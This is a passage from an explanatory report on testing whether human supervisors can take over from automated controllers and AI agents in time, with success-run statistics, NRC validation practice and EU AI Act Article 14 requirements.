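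Fan-out gives a first estimate of how many such agents one person can handle. Suppose a haulier's booking agents work for 20 minutes between checkpoints and the supervisor needs 4 minutes to review each one's work. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. If the supervisor becomes careless and approves the work after 1 minute, the estimate rises to 21. But the formula applies only if each review restores acceptable performance, and a supervisor who approves a bad booking restarts the agent without correcting the error. A company that set staffing by approval times would therefore assign more agents to its least careful supervisors.

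It could guard against this by placing known errors in a sample of test bookings and counting only reviews that catch them. The test bookings should be separate from live ones so that a missed error does no harm. Reviews that take 4 minutes and catch most of the errors would justify at most six agents per supervisor, and fewer once the waits are included.

Agents may also fail together, because copies with the same model and instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. If a carrier changes its booking form, ten agents might all stop and ask what a new field means. Software that groups their questions could turn ten calls into one, but if the supervisor misunderstands the field, his answer produces ten wrong bookings. He could release one agent first, check its booking with the carrier and then release the other nine. If the agents misread the field without noticing, none of them calls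 the supervisor, so his queue doesn't alert him to the problem.

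## What evidence is enough to accept a handoff

A site cannot judge its handoffs only by how well a supervisor clears the queue, because the queue contains only the problems that machines have detected. The site also has to create problems on purpose and measure how the supervisor responds. The example of the tank that overflows in 20 minutes shows how such a test programme could work.

### A test programme for the tank

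The site first lists the situations in which the supervisor may have to take over, including those without an alarm, and works out how long he has in each. As before, an alarm takes 1 minute to reach him and the inlet valve takes 3 minutes to close. If the valve is stuck, he can stop the pump at once instead.

| Case | The clock starts when | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's readings conflict and it hands over | the alarm reaches the supervisor | 16 minutes |
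| The inlet valve will not close | the alarm reaches the supervisor | 19 minutes |
| The controller crashes without an alarm | the controller crashes | 17 minutes |
| The level sensor sticks at 60% | the sensor sticks | 17 minutes |

After a crash or a stuck sensor, the 17 minutes include however long the supervisor takes to notice that anything is wrong.

A site's list of faults should include some that its staff may not handle well, though the site will be tempted to leave most of these out. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), a guide for reviewing the human side of nuclear plant design, advises against relying too heavily on scenarios that are easy to run, likely to end well or close to textbook cases. It also calls for some scenarios that go beyond what the written procedures cover. One example is a leak from the reactor's cooling circuit into the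 steam system while the radiation monitors there are out of order. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The stuck sensor at the tank presents a similar problem.

The site then runs trials with the supervisors on the normal rota while they look after their usual other units. Some trials should fall in the last hours of a night shift. Supervisors know that trials take place but not when. To test a requested handoff, the site can make the display show a higher level than the real one, which puts the tank in no danger. A display that shows too low a level could cause a real overflow, so the stuck sensor should be tested on a simulator. Bainbridge warns that faked computer failures reduce operators' trust, and these trials carry the same risk. A warehouse can partly avoid this loss of trust by using real faults, such as an overloaded pallet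 with the wrong label.

In each trial, an observer records the time to first action, the time to stable control (here, a closed valve and a steady level), and whether the supervisor did the right thing. A supervisor who closes the valve after 4 minutes but reopens it after 7 because he decides the alarm was false fails the trial, despite his quick start.

The time a supervisor takes to understand the situation is harder to record. On a simulator, the site can freeze some trials, each at a different moment, and ask the supervisor why the controller handed over control and when the tank will overflow. With enough trials, the site can work out by which minute most supervisors can answer. Frozen trials can't count towards the success rate because they are never finished.

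Once supervisors can handle one call at a time, the site repeats the trials with several at once. It might stop three forklifts just before the tank alarm sounds, to test whether the supervisor turns to the tank first and still closes the valve in time. The site also repeats the relevant trials whenever the software, staffing or layout changes, because moving a screen or giving each supervisor ten more machines can matter as much as a new version of the controller.

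### How many trials are enough

Before the first trial, the site has to define success, for example as closing the valve within the time limit without doing anything harmful. If a supervisor succeeds with probability R in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. For R = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 0.0485, so a site with a true success rate of 95% or less has under a 5% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A site that has no failures in 59 trials can therefore claim a success rate above 95% with 95% confidence.

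Quality Digest gives the general formula, in which C is the confidence:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that more than 95% of handoffs succeed, a site needs 59 trials without a failure. To show the same for 99%, it needs 299. A site with a true success rate of 95% would wrongly pass the 59-trial test less than one time in 20. The confidence level describes this error rate, not the probability that this particular site is good.

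| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 90% row reflects the usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten. The 99% row is the best rate HSE considers achievable, so a plant that claims that rate should expect to run hundreds of trials.

A test that allows no failures will often reject a good site. A site with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, but a 76% chance of having at most one failure in 93. The site has to choose between these tests before it starts. Accendo Reliability points out that the formula no longer applies once a trial has failed, and that lowering the confidence afterwards is bad practice. Restarting the test is also bad practice unless the site has found and fixed the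 cause of the failure. With three attempts at the 59-trial test, a site with a true rate of 95% has about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

The same arithmetic applies to response times. With 95% confidence, the slowest of 59 independent responses is at least as long as the true 95th percentile. With only 20 drills, there is a 36% chance that all the responses were shorter than it. A plant that took its 13-minute figure from 20 drills could therefore design for too short a time.

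A site needs to count trials separately for each case that could do serious harm. If 58 of its 59 trials are ordinary alarms and one is a stuck sensor, they provide almost no evidence about stuck sensors, because a single success shows only that the success rate is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. At two trials a week, 59 trials of one case take about seven months and 299 take almost three years.

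### Ten trials each from six people

*Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997), a review of the mathematics, defines a success run as a series of independent tests without a failure. Trials on people are often not independent. Suppose six supervisors do ten trials each, all 60 trials succeed, and the site claims a 95% success rate. If a quarter of the people who do this job would never think to doubt the level sensor, the chance that six people picked at random include none of them is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. With such a group, the site would see 60 successes even though the true rate in the wider workforce is 75%.

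If each person either always succeeds or always fails, only the number of people counts. Six successes support a success rate of just 61% at 95% confidence. Real supervisors vary more than that from one trial to the next, and statisticians often use an approximation for such cases:

effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If it is 0.2 (an invented value), the 60 trials give as much information as 60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 21 independent trials, which support a success rate of about 87%.

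People also learn from experience. Drivers took control a second faster on their second takeover, and a supervisor who has been caught out by a stuck sensor will check for one next time. A supervisor's first encounter with a fault is therefore the most informative, but it can't be repeated. A company with several similar sites can pool the results of all its supervisors' first encounters. A site with only six supervisors can test them all, so it doesn't have to generalise to people it hasn't tested. It should then judge each supervisor separately and test newcomers before they work alone.

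### Validation of a nuclear control room

NUREG-0711 asks for a similar programme, called integrated system validation, in which crews work through scenarios with the finished displays, software and procedures. The tests should confirm that crews complete their tasks in time, with good situation awareness and an acceptable workload, even at minimum staffing. Scenarios should include high workload, conditions associated with fatigue, and a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period. This last scenario is much like what a supervisor faces when an alarm comes after hours of uneventful monitoring.

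Under the guide, the team running the tests must have had no part in the design. The participants should be licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and the plant should not pick crews known for good performance or people who took part in earlier evaluations. The plant trains the participants as it would train its own staff, without using the test scenarios, until their performance is stable. The simulator has to match the real control room, including its noise, lighting and data delays.

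NRC also distinguishes pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones, which help explain a result. The plant has to resolve any problem a pass/fail measure reveals before the design can be accepted. At the tank, closing the valve in time would be a pass/fail measure, and the answers to awareness questions could be diagnostic. But if the same supervisor also decides when to restart the pump, a wrong answer about the cause should count as a failure, because he may restart it before the fault is fixed.

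The validation criteria don't specify a number of trials. They require the plant to document the "statistical and logical bases" for its conclusion and to leave a margin, because real performance may vary more than test performance. Full-simulator sessions with licensed crews are expensive, so a plant will usually have too few for a success run. If eight crews all succeed in a scenario, the plant can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 69%. These sessions are therefore better for exposing serious design flaws than for measuring how often people fail. A warehouse can stage a stopped forklift cheaply and often, so it could adopt the NRC's safeguards against bias and run many more trials.

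Crews in a simulator also know they are being tested. NRC lists several ways this can distort results, such as participants trying harder because someone is watching. Unannounced trials during normal work reduce this effect but give the site less control over what else is happening.

### What Article 14 requires, and of which systems

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

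- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These requirements overlap with three of the four views of a safe handoff, but not with the one about time. Article 14 sets no response time, success rate or limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

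The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and changed how Article 14 applies in industry. An AI system can count as high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. It can also count as high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

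| AI system | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs third-party assessment | Yes, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of an automated forklift | Only through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
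| Agent that only rebooks freight | Probably not | None |

A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. A forklift's person detector qualifies, but software that only plans shorter routes qualifies only if its failure would endanger someone. The tank's controller could fall outside Article 14 even if an overflow would be deadly, because a chemical tank is not a public utility and the controller may not be part of a listed product.

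The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Systems already on the market before their new compliance date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a waterworks that installs an AI controller in mid-2027 might not have to comply for years.

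### A stop button and a supervisor who uses it in time

Article 14 gives a supervisor the means to intervene, but a company could provide those means without knowing whether anyone can use them in time. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways auditors might check compliance. They could use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and warned about over-reliance. Or they could run an empirical test, having overseers monitor the system for a set time to see whether the overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly.

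The tank would pass the checklist because its supervisor has a control that closes the valve, a training certificate and the authority to act. But only a trial at ordinary workload would show that a few minutes of other work can make him respond too late.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests are expensive, require expertise in psychology or user studies, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can justify it afterwards as the best possible. Their paper is a position paper and includes no trial of either method.

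They suggest combining the two, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems the wrong trigger for handoffs, because the checklist for the tank gives a clear but misleading result. It would be better to decide whether to require a test based on how much harm a late response could do. A checklist may be enough for a forklift that waits with its forks down, but a company that relies on a person to prevent an overflow should have to show that people do prevent it.

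### Drills, rare faults and changing software

The more trials a site runs, the less they resemble real handoffs. If the tank's controller has five real handoffs a year and the site runs two trials a week, about 95% of the alarms are trials, and supervisors will soon assume that any alarm is one. They may respond faster because someone is watching, or more slowly because they think nothing is at stake. Running fewer trials would make each one more surprising but give weaker statistics. The site can reduce the problem by spreading trials over many supervisors and machines, and by timing every real handoff the same way it times trials. If responses are much slower in real handoffs than in trials, the site should rely on the real response times.

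Trials also cannot establish very low failure rates. Even if 299 perfect trials showed that supervisors succeed 99% of the time, a 1% failure rate at five handoffs a year would mean an overflow every 20 years. Supporting 99.9% would take 2,995 trials, or nearly 29 years at two a week. If an overflow every 20 years is unacceptable, the site also needs an automatic switch. Running more trials would not cover faults that nobody thought to list.

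A simulator leaves out some of the pressures of real work, such as the conflicts between productivity and safety that NRC gives as an example. In a simulated warehouse, a supervisor can keep a forklift stopped while he checks the load without making a customer wait for the pallets. A one-hour session also can't reproduce the conditions of the seventh hour of a quiet night shift. Live trials are better in both respects, but a site cannot safely stage its most dangerous faults on live equipment.

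Frequent software updates can leave a site with too few trials of each version. If the tank's controller gets a new version every month, the site runs only eight or nine trials on each one and never reaches 59 for any version. It can combine trials from different versions only if the supervisor's task has stayed the same. Similarly, NRC expects a new validation when a plant change alters people's tasks, or how complex or demanding they are, but may not require one for minor changes.

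To check whether the task has changed, the site can run recorded sensor data through the old and new versions of the controller. It then compares when each version hands over, what state it leaves the valve and pump in, and what its briefing contains. If any of these differ materially, the count restarts for the affected cases. An AI agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input, so the site has to run each recording several times. If another company hosts the model, the site also needs that company to agree not to change it without notice.

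An update can make earlier handoff trials obsolete even if it improves the controller. For example, if the updated controller can resolve four out of five conflicting readings by itself, a supervisor who used to get five handoffs a year will get only one. That handoff is likely to be harder, and the supervisor will have had less practice.
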